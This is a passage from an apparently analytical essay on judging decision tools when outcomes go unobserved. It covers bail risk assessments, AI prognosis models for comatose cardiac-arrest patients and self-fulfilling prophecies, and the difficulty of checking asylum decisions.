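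The missing outcomes also make some kinds of advice easier to test than others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem as a student consultant to a small-loans company. The company could use repayment records to check the software's advice to refuse loans that a human officer had approved, but not its advice to approve loans that the officer had refused. Similarly, a court can test a tool's advice to detain people whom judges released, but it can't directly test the advice to release people whom judges detained, which would matter most to anyone hoping to reduce the jail population.

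### Comparing lenient judges with strict ones

Some judges release many more people than others. Where a court assigns cases at random, the judges should see similar defendants on average. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who coined the term "selective labels" in 2017, proposed using the differences in release rates to test a tool.

In an invented example, a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 1,000 cases at random. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 180 fail. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 150 fail. Researchers then use a tool to pick the 100 riskiest of the 900 people the lenient judge released. If 60 of those 100 failed, jailing them would have left 800 people free and 120 failures, compared with the strict judge's 150. Every outcome in this calculation is on record, because the tool selects only from people the lenient judge released. The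 comparison gives no information about the 100 people the lenient judge jailed.

Kleinberg and the same colleagues applied this idea to real bail cases in 2018, using their own machine-learning model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the results. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from every level of risk instead of starting with the riskiest. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor crimes and treating low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. In simulations, following the model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. The team tried a range of assumptions about the defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed.

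These gains are large, but they are simulated and depend on courts following the model. "Crime" in this study also mostly meant failing to appear in court. The comparison treats a judge's decision as a prediction, which it may not be. A judge who releases a high-risk shoplifter may know that he will probably miss his hearing, but think this matters less than a missed hearing in a robbery case. That judge would be weighing errors differently rather than predicting badly. This objection applies less to bail than to sentencing, because the law limits what judges may consider when setting bail. The gains also remained after checks for sympathy towards defendants with jobs or families.

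The economist Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and still found that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction errors. Replacing judges' decisions with a model's where those errors occurred gave better results, but whether to replace *all* their decisions depended on how one valued the outcomes.

### Randomising whether the judge sees the score

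The Dane County trial avoids comparing one judge with another. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in order, so prosecutors couldn't choose a defendant's group. The experiment was acceptable in a court because the judge still made every decision.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The version published in September 2025 still uses interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases. Their method can measure how much the PSA changes the judge's error rate, even though nobody can know the error rate itself.

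Random assignment means that both groups should contain the same share of people who would commit no new crime if released on a signature bond. Judges give each of these people either a signature bond, which researchers can see was correct, or cash bail, which researchers can't see was needless. If the share of correct releases rises by two points when the judge sees the PSA, the share of needless bail must have fallen by two points. Researchers can directly compare the share of releases that end in a new crime, because those are visible in both groups.

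The judge departed from the PSA's recommendation in 284 of 943 cases (30%) without the printout and 232 of 948 (24%) with it, according to the counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' earlier draft. So the recommendation had some influence, but it didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy. In Imai and colleagues' preliminary counts, releases followed by a new crime fell from 22.4% of cases to 21.3%, and correct releases rose from 52.4% to 53.1%. Together that is 1.7 points fewer errors, with a margin of error of about seven points either way. The printout could therefore still have a modest benefit or a modest harm, and the full data may show one.

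The researchers also asked how the PSA would have done alone. This is harder to answer because no defendant's case was decided that way. In 195 control cases, the judge gave a signature bond where the PSA recommended cash bail, and the outcomes show which was right. In another 89, the judge imposed cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved if released on one. The judge could have been right in anywhere from none of these cases to all 89, depending on how many of the defendants would have offended. With the control group alone, the difference between the judge's and the PSA's error rates can therefore be narrowed only to a range 19 percentage points wide (178/943). Combining both groups narrows the range further.

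Even so, the data showed that the PSA alone would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge did. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024 that the researchers gave the same information, was also harsher than the judge, though a model that old is weak evidence about current ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues then varied how bad they considered needless bail compared with a release that ends in a new crime. If needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad, the judge is the better choice. Below that figure, the data don't settle which is better, so a court that considers a new crime four times as bad as needless bail can't use the trial to choose.

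The trial compared the judge with the PSA's recommendations, which depend on where the formula draws the line between a signature bond and cash bail. The result therefore does not by itself show that the judge predicts better than the PSA. With the same scores, a county that drew the line higher would impose cash bail needlessly in fewer cases, but it would also release more people who go on to commit crimes. Part of the PSA's harshness may come from how the formula weights these two errors.

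The definition of a correct decision is also narrow. The analysis counts cash bail as correct if the defendant would have offended on a signature bond, whether or not bail prevented a crime. For the 53 people who committed new crimes despite cash bail, the decision to impose it would mostly count as correct. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Removing it would require stronger assumptions.

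Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang in which a minority of the 62 judges beat the algorithm when they overrode it. Those judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which did little to predict misconduct. A court might let only the more successful judges override the tool, but identifying them requires outcome data that is hard to get.

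### Arrests are on record, crimes are not

Even for released defendants, courts can measure crime only through arrests, and the share of crimes that lead to an arrest can differ from place to place. Suppose 30% of released defendants in each of two towns commit an assault, and police make an arrest for half of the assaults in one town and a quarter in the other. A tool trained on arrests will put the risk at 15% in the first town and 7.5% in the second, and will still look well calibrated when researchers test it against arrests.

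Good evidence shows that, for drug and traffic offences, police are more likely to arrest members of racial minorities who commit them. Researchers have therefore increasingly tested risk tools on arrests for violent crime, which some call "the most unbiased criterion" available. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) sets out three arguments for that view. First, the racial mix of violent offenders that victims describe in surveys roughly matches the mix among people arrested. Second, among violent crimes that police know about, Black offenders are, if anything, less likely than White offenders to be arrested. Third, police have much less discretion over arrests for stabbings than for drug possession.

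The arguments make it unlikely that racial bias in arrests accounts for most of the difference in recorded violence, but they don't establish that an arrest is equally likely whoever commits a violent crime and wherever it happens. Fogliato and colleagues tested this on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one offender and one victim. For murder and rape, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested White offenders more often, largely because police forces with a larger share of Black offenders arrested offenders less often overall. That may be because police neglect crimes with Black victims, or because witnesses who distrust the police are less willing to help.

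The researchers also tried to isolate the effect of race with a statistical model, but the size and even the direction of the effect changed with the crimes they included. So it would be wrong to conclude that violent-crime arrests simply favour Black offenders. Variation between places and types of offence may matter more to a risk tool. Where few offences lead to an arrest, as with some sex crimes, a tool that relies on arrests will badly underestimate the risk. The study also covers only crimes that police knew about, so the share of all crimes that lead to an arrest is probably lower still.

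"The least biased measure available" may well be right as a comparison with other kinds of arrest. But a missed court date is arguably a better outcome for testing a tool, since the court knows who turned up and its record doesn't depend on how many officers patrol a street. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recommend putting more confidence in studies that use outcomes like this. However, missing a court date is a much less serious outcome, and few people want to jail someone mainly because he might miss a hearing.

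Extra information can be harmful when a tool predicts a proxy. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If where people live has little effect on how much crime they commit, that person has probably committed fewer crimes than the other, because each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. He is therefore less likely to commit another crime, but more likely to be arrested again because his neighbourhood is still heavily policed. Adding the neighbourhood to the tool would improve its predictions of arrest but worsen its predictions of crime.

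A developer who checked the tool against arrests would see only the improvement. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied the effect in data on 25,918 real arrests, but they had to simulate the crimes because no dataset records them. So whether to include the neighbourhood in a real tool depends on an assumption about criminal behaviour that the developer usually can't test.

### Accuracy figures, and one without its calculation

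The most common measure of a risk tool's accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who failed has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The share of correct predictions can be misleading when failures are rare. A tool that labeled all 705 released defendants in the Dane County control group non-violent would have been right 95% of the time.

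For six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. For nine tools that courts use at sentencing, the range is 0.42 to 0.82, or 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. The tools do better than chance, but they often rank two defendants in the wrong order. An AUC measures only how well a tool ranks defendants by risk. A tool that reported double every defendant's true risk would have the same AUC, but a court that applied a threshold to its scores would detain far too many people. Courts need calibrated probabilities, but very few studies report whether the tools provide them.

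It is less clear whether the tools predict reoffending better than people do. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) discusses an experiment in which 400 people recruited online read short descriptions of real defendants and predicted who would reoffend within two years. They were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the participants did so well because they learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges don't. People did considerably worse in studies without that feedback. The review concludes that risk tools have real but limited predictive power, that comparisons with human judges give mixed results, and that the tools have had at most modest effects on what courts do.

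These figures all come with a stated outcome and method, but one published by Michigan's Department of Corrections doesn't. On 1 December 2026, the department began piloting a new system in some of its men's prisons for assigning security levels, which affect how freely prisoners can move and which courses they can take. The department had announced that the system would make predictions of future violence about 30% more accurate, but as Cartwright (2026) reported in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, it didn't explain how it arrived at the number.

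The 30% figure could mean very different things. If the old system had an AUC of 0.60, a 30% improvement might mean an AUC of 0.78, higher than any pretrial tool in the review. It might also mean a 30% larger advantage over guessing, which would raise the AUC to only 0.63, a hardly noticeable change. Or the system might now identify 13 of every 100 prisoners who go on to be violent, up from 10. By the time the pilot began, Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) was describing the 30% as a target for reducing the risk of violence. That is a different claim, because a prison could predict violence better without preventing any of it.

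It isn't clear that the system counts as AI. Its developer, the nonprofit Recidiviz, says it follows rules and doesn't use AI to classify prisoners (Knutsson, 2026, *Is AI deciding who's dangerous in Michigan prisons?*). That makes the missing calculation harder to excuse, since a rules-based score should be easy to publish and test.

The pilot will produce outcomes for every prisoner, but only at the security level the prison assigned him. If a man in a high-security unit attacks nobody, the score may have been too high or the restrictions may have worked, and his record is the same either way. Needless restriction is also easy to overlook. Hakim Crampton of Citizens for Prison Reform told Daily Press about a young man who was refused parole because the prison still classed him as a gang member. A review found that he had left the gang years earlier, and he was later released, but statistics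 on prison violence would have included him only as a prisoner who caused no trouble.

### What complete outcome data would leave undecided

In the Dane County control group, the PSA recommended cash bail for 344 people and the judge imposed it on 238. Suppose researchers somehow learned what every defendant would have done under every possible decision, with no crime missing from the record, and found that following the PSA would have prevented 30 more crimes and imposed needless bail on 76 more people. A court that considers a crime four times as bad as needless bail should then follow the PSA, because 4 × 30 is more than 76, while a court that considers them equally bad should follow the judge.

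Courts would also need to decide which failures count and how much weight to give each. Far more of the released defendants missed court than committed a violent crime, and any formula that turns three scores into one recommendation has to equate some number of missed hearings with an assault. Some legislatures tell judges to consider both flight and new crime, while the New York statute that Imai and colleagues cite concerns only the risk of flight.

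## Prognosis after cardiac arrest, where the decision can erase the outcome

When a court jails a defendant, the outcome of releasing him is visibly missing from the data. But when doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient they expect never to recover, the data record a death, which appears to confirm their forecast.

Cardiac arrest cuts off oxygen to the brain, and many people stay in a coma after doctors restart their hearts. Over the next few days, doctors try to predict whether the patient can wake up. They check whether the pupils react to light, record the brain's electrical activity with an electroencephalogram (EEG), scan the brain and test the blood for signs of damaged nerve cells. If the outlook seems hopeless, they and the family usually agree to withdraw life-sustaining treatment such as a ventilator, and the patient nearly always dies. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication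 in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest* (Rajajee, Muehlschlegel and colleagues, 2023) reports that withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment is the most common cause of death after cardiac arrest in the United States, and that it happens to 40 to 80% of comatose survivors. Researchers are now training AI models to predict whether these patients can wake up, mostly using the records of past patients.

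### A forecast that supplies its own evidence

Suppose an AI model marks 100 comatose patients as hopeless, but 20 of them would have recovered with continued treatment. Doctors trust the model and withdraw treatment from all 100, who die. The hospital now has 100 forecasts of a poor outcome and 100 poor outcomes, so the model appears to be 100% accurate. It was wrong about 20 patients, but nobody can find out who they were or that the model made any mistakes.

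In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that brings about the predicted outcome because people act on it. The prophecy was "transformative" for the 20 patients who would otherwise have recovered. It was merely "operative" for the other 80, because it determined how they died but they would have done badly anyway. Nobody can tell the two groups apart, so even the 80 correct forecasts are no evidence that the model works.

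Doctors can easily see the opposite mistake. Suppose the model gives another 100 patients a good chance and 30 of them never regain consciousness. Because doctors continued treatment, they will see all 30 failures. They therefore regularly see, often in distressing circumstances, that they were too hopeful about a patient, but never find out when they were too pessimistic. Mertens and colleagues think this could make doctors more pessimistic over time, which seems plausible, though they didn't measure it.

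A better model can also look worse. Suppose a new model correctly identifies the 20 patients who could have recovered. Measured against the hospital's records, in which all 100 patients died, its accuracy is 80%, while the old model's is 100%. Training the new model on those records would teach it to repeat the old mistakes.

Researchers can reduce the problem by hiding a new test's results from the doctors who treat the patients, so that the results can't lead to withdrawals of life support that then seem to confirm the test. Mertens and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 of 73 studies did this. Hiding the results isn't always possible, because an EEG may reveal seizures that doctors ought to treat. It also doesn't help when the doctors' existing tests wrongly predict a poor outcome for the same patients as the new test does.

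### Staying accurate while doing harm

A hospital that monitors a model's accuracy after doctors start using it can still miss that the model is harmful, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023). Their main example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer.

A hospital gives radiotherapy to 200 patients, half with slow-growing tumours and half with fast-growing ones. Six months later, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second are alive. The hospital wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it builds a model to predict survival and reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, whose forecast is better. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. In the next 200 patients, 60 of those with slow-growing tumours are again alive after six months, but only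 20 of those with fast-growing ones are.

The new policy has caused 20 deaths, yet the model now looks better because its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients, has risen from 0.60 to 0.71. The hospital widened the gap in outcomes that the model predicts by taking treatment away from the patients with the worse forecast.

The proof covers a simplified setting with two kinds of patient and one treatment, which either everyone or nobody received before the model was introduced. In one case, the treatment helps both kinds of patient and everyone used to receive it. If the hospital now gives it only to patients with a good forecast, those who lose it do worse, but the AUC cannot fall. This is true however accurate the model was on past data. Conversely, a model that directs an effective treatment to high-risk patients can have a lower AUC afterwards, because fewer of them go on to have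 the bad outcome it predicted. A hospital that looked only at the AUC might therefore keep the harmful model and drop the useful one.

Checking calibration would expose the problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment hasn't improved any treatment decisions. Either doctors are treating patients as they did before, or they have changed the treatment only where it makes no difference. This is a danger with coma patients. If doctors already withdrew treatment from a certain kind of patient, a model trained on those deaths will predict that such patients die. Doctors will go on withdrawing treatment, and the model's calibration will stay excellent however many of those patients could have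 recovered.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not others, then comparing their patients' outcomes, much as the Dane County trial did with one judge's cases. Such a trial could show whether a coma model leads to more deaths, but not which patients would have recovered. Some families also wouldn't regard every extra survivor as a success.

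### Asking experts what would have happened

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to fill the gap with expert judgment. They studied 2,391 patients at a single US hospital between 2010 and 2022 who were comatose after resuscitation. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, while 340 had a known poor outcome, either brain death or discharge without waking up. The outcome for the other 1,431 was uncertain. With continued treatment for everyone, the share who recovered could have been anywhere from 26%, if none of the 1,431 had recovered, to 86%, if all of them had. That range is more than twice as wide as the ranges for bail in Dane County.

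Doctors withdrew treatment from 867 of the 1,431 patients because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Elmer and colleagues included them because doctors may have held back some treatments, such as support for failing kidneys, in ways the data didn't capture. That is reasonable, but the headline figures therefore cover more than withdrawal of life support.

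The researchers recruited 38 experts from several countries. The experts met by video in groups of three or four to discuss each case, and they saw the original scans and EEGs and could ask for more information. Each expert then separately estimated the probability that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive if treatment had continued, choosing from seven ranges from zero to more than 50%.

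| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert put it this high | All the experts did | None did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 (64%) | 227 (16%) | 518 (36%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31%) | 70 (5%) | 988 (69%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14%) | 18 (1%) | 1,228 (86%) |

The 913 cases are limited evidence that patients could have recovered. The median estimate was below 1%, and "at least one expert" is a lenient standard when the experts' judgments are noisy. If a patient has no chance and each of three experts independently has a one in five chance of mistakenly estimating 1% or more, at least one of them will do so 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). The 227 cases where all the experts saw a chance are better evidence, but the chance was usually small. If each of those patients had a 5% chance, continuing treatment would have led to about 11 recoveries. However, the experts learned to make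 these judgments in a field where excessive pessimism is rarely discovered, so some of the 518 might have recovered too.

Elmer and colleagues checked the panel in two ways. At least a year after the first review, they showed experts 34 of the same cases again without telling them. The typical expert chose the same range, and most answers moved by no more than one step. The researchers also included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome. The median estimate for these patients was that recovery was "more likely than not", and the most pessimistic answer was a 25 to 50% chance of recovery.

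These are good results, but they leave out the most important cases. The first check shows only that experts agree with themselves. In the second, the experts had information from the whole hospital stay, which may have made the recoveries easy to spot. That check also didn't include patients with known poor outcomes, who would have shown whether the experts were too hopeful. For the uncertain cases, the experts knew that the patients had died. Different experts also often disagreed with each other. In 271 cases (19%), their answers were at least three steps apart, for example "no chance" and a chance of 5 to 10%.

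Assumptions about patients who die after life-sustaining treatment is withdrawn can affect what doctors believe about a drug. *Young ERC Resuscitation Science Masterclass Journal Club article* (Santos-Miranda, Glassl and colleagues, 2026) discusses a reanalysis of a trial that compared two heart-rhythm drugs with a placebo. Doctors withdrew life-sustaining treatment from 14% and 14.5% of patients in the two drug groups and 10.8% in the placebo group. The usual analysis, which counts every death as a failure of the trial treatment, found no significant benefit from either drug. Other assumptions about what would have happened without withdrawal gave larger estimates of benefit, especially for one of the drugs, but no data could show which assumption was right.

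### Ten ways of filling in the missing outcomes

AI developers face the same choice when they train a model. Schoeffer and colleagues use the term "label indeterminacy" for the problem that some correct answers are unknowable and there is no principled way to choose between methods of filling them in. They trained ten models on data from 2,676 patients, 1,650 of whom had died after treatment was withdrawn. Each model used a different method to fill in the missing outcomes, and several of the methods drew on estimates from the panel of 38 experts. The table shows six of the ten models.

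| How the method handles patients who died after withdrawal | AUC on patients with known outcomes | Share of withdrawn patients to whom the model gives a 1% chance or less |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Assume that none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar patient with a known outcome | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Use the experts' average estimate | 0.927 | 6.9% |
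| Use the most optimistic expert's estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |
| Add only the cases that all the experts put at 1% or less | 0.924 | 43.9% |

A hospital that tested the models in the usual way, on patients whose outcomes it knew, would have no reason to prefer one to another. But if doctors used 1% as the cut-off for continuing treatment, one model would support withdrawing it from more than half of these patients and another from almost none.

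For 323 of the 1,650 patients (19.6%), at least one model predicted effectively no chance of recovery (1% or less) while another predicted more than 10%. The model based on the most optimistic expert gave one patient a chance of over 70%, while the model that copied the most similar patient gave under 5%. These two models disagreed in the opposite direction for another patient, so the developers couldn't fix the disagreement by raising or lowering all of one model's predictions.

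The 19.6% figure compares the most optimistic of ten models with the least optimistic, and not all ten are equally credible. The largest disagreement, over 202 patients, was between the model that assumed every withdrawal was correct and the one that copied the outcome of the most similar patient. A careful developer might reject both methods, since doctors make mistakes and many of the patients who died had no close match among the others. Even without those two, the model based on the most optimistic expert gave more than a 10% chance to 35 patients to whom the model trained only on known outcomes gave 1% or less.

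In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when developers try to fit a model to both kinds of evidence at once. Their data came from the same expert study and included 1,068 patients with known outcomes and 1,429 without. They trained a neural network to predict the known outcomes while staying close to the experts' average estimate for each of the other patients. One setting controlled how much weight the experts' estimates received, and another gave extra weight to known poor outcomes. For comparison, they also trained a simpler model, based on decision trees, that used the experts' averages as ordinary training data.

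| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes (lower is better) | Average distance from the experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 percentage points |
| Neural network, moderate use of experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Neural network, heavy use of experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |
| Decision trees with experts' averages | 0.878 | 0.173 | 16 points |

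The AUC barely changes between the models, although they behave very differently. The network trained only on known outcomes learned from a group in which 68% recovered, and it gave the other patients much higher chances of recovery than the experts did. The network that relied heavily on the experts' judgments matched them closely, but it gave low probabilities of recovery to many patients who in fact recovered. Its Brier score was 0.407, much worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% for every patient.

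That extreme result exaggerates how much accuracy a developer has to give up. The network that scored 0.407 also counted each known poor outcome 32 times, which would make almost any model overpredict poor outcomes. The decision trees didn't use this weighting and lost much less accuracy. The models also used only a few early facts, such as age, heart rhythm and response to pain, whereas the experts saw scans and EEGs, so better inputs might reduce the trade-off. Shen and colleagues don't treat the experts' estimates as the truth, and a model that agrees with the panel could share its mistakes.

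### What the remedies cost patients and families

Waiting longer before withdrawing treatment lets some patients show that the forecast was wrong. The guidelines from Rajajee and colleagues recommend waiting at least 72 hours before making a forecast, and longer if the outlook is unclear and the family wants to continue. Doctors often don't wait that long. Lagebrant's *Feasibility study of predicting functional outcome after cardiac arrest* describes a large trial in which doctors withdrew treatment after a median of 141 hours for patients who had a formal assessment and 53 hours for those who didn't, though some of the early withdrawals were for other medical reasons. Among the patients in the expert study who woke and left hospital, a quarter took more than 91 hours to wake.

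*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients at German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors didn't withdraw treatment for at least four weeks. Of the 29 patients who were tested in the first week and later recovered well, 5 had no pupil or corneal reflexes, usually a very bad sign. By the end of the second week, this was true of only 1 of 33. One of the 15 patients with at least two bad signs in the first week recovered well, but none of the 16 with at least two by the end of the second week did.

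That supports waiting, but 16 patients are too few to establish that such a case is hopeless. If these patients had a 10% chance of recovery, 16 in a row would fail to recover about 19% of the time. Ruling out a 1% chance with 95% confidence would take about 300 patients with no recoveries. Larger studies in South Korea and Italy, where doctors rarely or never withdraw treatment, also found no false alarms when two recommended tests both pointed to a poor outcome, which makes the result considerably more convincing. But most of the German patients who did badly never had two bad signs, so their outlook was still unclear after two weeks of waiting.

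A year later, 33 of the 101 patients had a good outcome, 25 were alive with moderately severe or severe disability, and 43 were dead, eight of whom had died after more than six months. For some families, waiting brought the outcome they feared. Mertens and colleagues write that continuing treatment just to test a credible forecast of a poor outcome arguably harms the patient, even if it would help doctors treat others better.

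Researchers can use data from places where doctors rarely withdraw life support, without asking more of patients elsewhere. Rajajee and colleagues consider studies from East Asia less prone to self-fulfilling prophecies because withdrawal is rare, but they add that doctors there often choose not to escalate treatment, for instance by not resuscitating a patient after a second cardiac arrest. Differences in intensive care also make it harder to apply the results in other countries. This evidence depends on patients and families living with severe brain damage that families elsewhere might have chosen to avoid.

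Expert panels impose no extra treatment on anyone, but the review of 1,431 cases from a single hospital took 1,032 hours of expert time, or about 43 minutes per case. A family that relies on a model trained on the experts' estimates also takes a risk it can't measure. A patient who might have recovered will die if the experts were too pessimistic, and another will spend longer in intensive care without benefit if they were too optimistic.

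Schoeffer and colleagues suggest having AI predict something else, such as how experts judged similar patients in the past or whether they agreed. Developers can check such predictions by asking more experts. A doctor might then learn that specialists usually disagree about similar cases, which is a good reason to wait or seek another opinion. But the family wants to know whether the patient will wake up, and doctors under pressure might easily mistake "most experts would be pessimistic" for an answer. This remedy is more honest about what the model can predict, but waiting and data from other countries provide actual outcomes.

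### Which recovery counts

Even a perfect forecast depends on a definition of a good outcome. Elmer and colleagues counted patients as having a good outcome if they left hospital conscious, including those who depended on others for daily care. The guidelines from Rajajee and colleagues class the same degree of dependence as a poor outcome. Part of this difference is factual. Elmer and colleagues point out that most patients' abilities improve in the months after discharge, while the guidelines use outcomes measured after three months or more. Longer follow-up can show how many people regain their independence, but not whether a life of permanent dependence is a good outcome.

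Researchers have to choose which outcomes count as good, and that choice changes the results. The German study used a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death) and counted 0 to 3 as good. Nine patients scored 4, so including them would have raised the share of good outcomes from 33% to 42%. The protocol for an international study, *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest*, defines 4 to 6 as "poor" and 5 to 6 as "extremely poor".

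Suppose a patient has a 5% chance of recovering independence, a 15% chance of being conscious but dependent on others, and an 80% chance of never waking up. A model trained to count any conscious survival as a good outcome would report a 20% chance of one, while a model trained to count only independence would report 5%, even though both give the three outcomes the same probabilities. A family that hears only the percentage could make a different choice depending on which model the hospital uses.

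The cut-off for continuing treatment is a value judgment too. Elmer and colleagues used 1% because medical professionals in an earlier survey had considered it important. By the formula for a decision threshold, continuing treatment whenever the chance of recovery is above 1% means counting a lost recovery as 99 times as bad as prolonging treatment for someone who won't recover. The ratio is 19 to 1 for a 5% cut-off and 9 to 1 for a 10% cut-off.

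Elmer and colleagues accept that families can rightly choose withdrawal even when they believe recovery is possible, so the 913 cases should not all be counted as mistakes. The right choice depends largely on what the patient would have wanted, which someone else usually has to judge. A person who would rather die than depend on others permanently has no reason to want treatment for the sake of that 15%, however accurate the forecast is.

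## Asylum claims, where the facts exist but rarely come to light

An asylum officer seldom finds out whether she was right, whichever way she decides, whereas doctors who keep treating a comatose patient eventually see whether he wakes up. Asylum seekers say that someone in their home country has persecuted them or will persecute them if they return. These claims are factual, and some are false, but events after the decision rarely show which ones.

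### Two questions with different standards of proof

The officer has to decide whether the events in the claimant's story happened, and whether the claimant would be in real danger after going back. UK law sets a different standard for each part. According to guidance from the Upper Tribunal, which hears asylum appeals, the claimant must first show that they more likely than not have a characteristic, such as a religion or a political opinion, that could cause them to fear persecution. *MAH (Egypt) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2023), published by the legal information service EIN, explains that the claimant needs to show only "a reasonable degree of likelihood" of the danger. The US Supreme Court suggested in 1987 that a one-in-ten chance of persecution could be enough under the similar American test.

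When a one-in-ten risk of torture is enough to qualify for protection, a wrong refusal is hard to recognise even if someone tracks what happens next. Suppose a country sends back 100 people who each face that risk. About 90 of them will not be tortured, yet the country should have protected all 100.

### Why neither decision gets tested

Refusals could still provide useful evidence if anyone tracked large groups of refused claimants. But many never leave, and governments rarely follow the ones who do. In 2020 Human Rights Watch reported finding 138 people who were killed after the United States deported them to El Salvador. Not all of them had claimed asylum, and the true number killed could be much higher, because no government or international body was systematically monitoring deportees.

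When an asylum claim is accepted, the decision can't be checked, because the refugee stays and nobody learns what would have happened to them if sent back. A bail judge at least sees what happens to the people she releases.

Governments check asylum decisions mainly by having other officials review them. Tuckett (2026), the UK's independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, examined the UK's system in *An inspection of asylum casework*. Reviewers at the Home Office, the interior ministry, score a sample of decisions. In the year to October 2025, they rated 54% of 3,040 decisions satisfactory. Another 40% contained significant or worse errors, but the reviewers thought the outcome was correct. In the other 6%, the outcome was "probably wrong" or the official had made a serious mistake on a matter such as safeguarding.

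A reviewer mostly works from the official's own file. If the official never asked about the claimant's arrest, the reviewer can notice the missing question but can't learn the answer. A real refugee may have a thin file, particularly after a hurried interview, so a lack of evidence doesn't make a grant of asylum likely to be wrong. Most of the officials Tuckett surveyed thought the standard two-hour interview was too short. A Home Office team nevertheless concluded that 37 of the 47 grants it examined were likely to be incorrect because they rested on too little evidence.

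Appeals are a better check because a tribunal can hear the claimant and see new evidence. But successful claimants have no reason to appeal, so tribunals are far less likely to discover a false claim that an official accepted. Tuckett also found that officials got no regular feedback from hearings about the decisions they had made. Since a change of computer system, the ministry hadn't even been able to send its offices data on how appeals ended.

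### What disagreement between judges proves

In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), law professors Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared how often different US adjudicators granted asylum. In Miami's immigration court, one judge granted it to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. In 2016, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, adjusted for differences between cases and estimated that a typical applicant's chance of success could differ by around 50 percentage points from one judge to another.

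The Miami figures imply a minimum error rate, even though nobody knows which claims were true. Suppose the two judges received the same mix of cases, and a share q of the applicants were entitled to asylum. The judge who granted 5% must have been wrong in at least |q − 0.05| of cases, and the judge who granted 88% in at least |0.88 − q|. These add up to at least 0.83 for any q, so the two judges' error rates average at least 41.5%.

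The calculation can't show who was wrong. If 5% of the applicants deserved asylum, the strict judge may have made no mistakes, and if 88% did, the lenient one may have made none. The true error rate could also be much higher than the minimum, because two judges who each accept half of their applicants might have chosen opposite halves if they had seen the same people. A noise audit, which gives several judges the same file, would reveal such disagreements, but not a mistake that every judge makes, such as one caused by a false belief about how frightened people behave.

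Some of the variation may come from judges applying different thresholds rather than seeing the facts differently. If one judge thinks the law requires a 10% risk and another thinks it requires 20%, evidence about the claimant's country can't show which of them, if either, has read the law correctly. Acceptance rates in Canada and Australia seem to depend on the decision-maker. In an interview with UNSW (2019) about why, the Canadian legal scholar Hilary Evans Cameron pointed to the doubts that officials are often left with.

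### Which mistake the law should prefer

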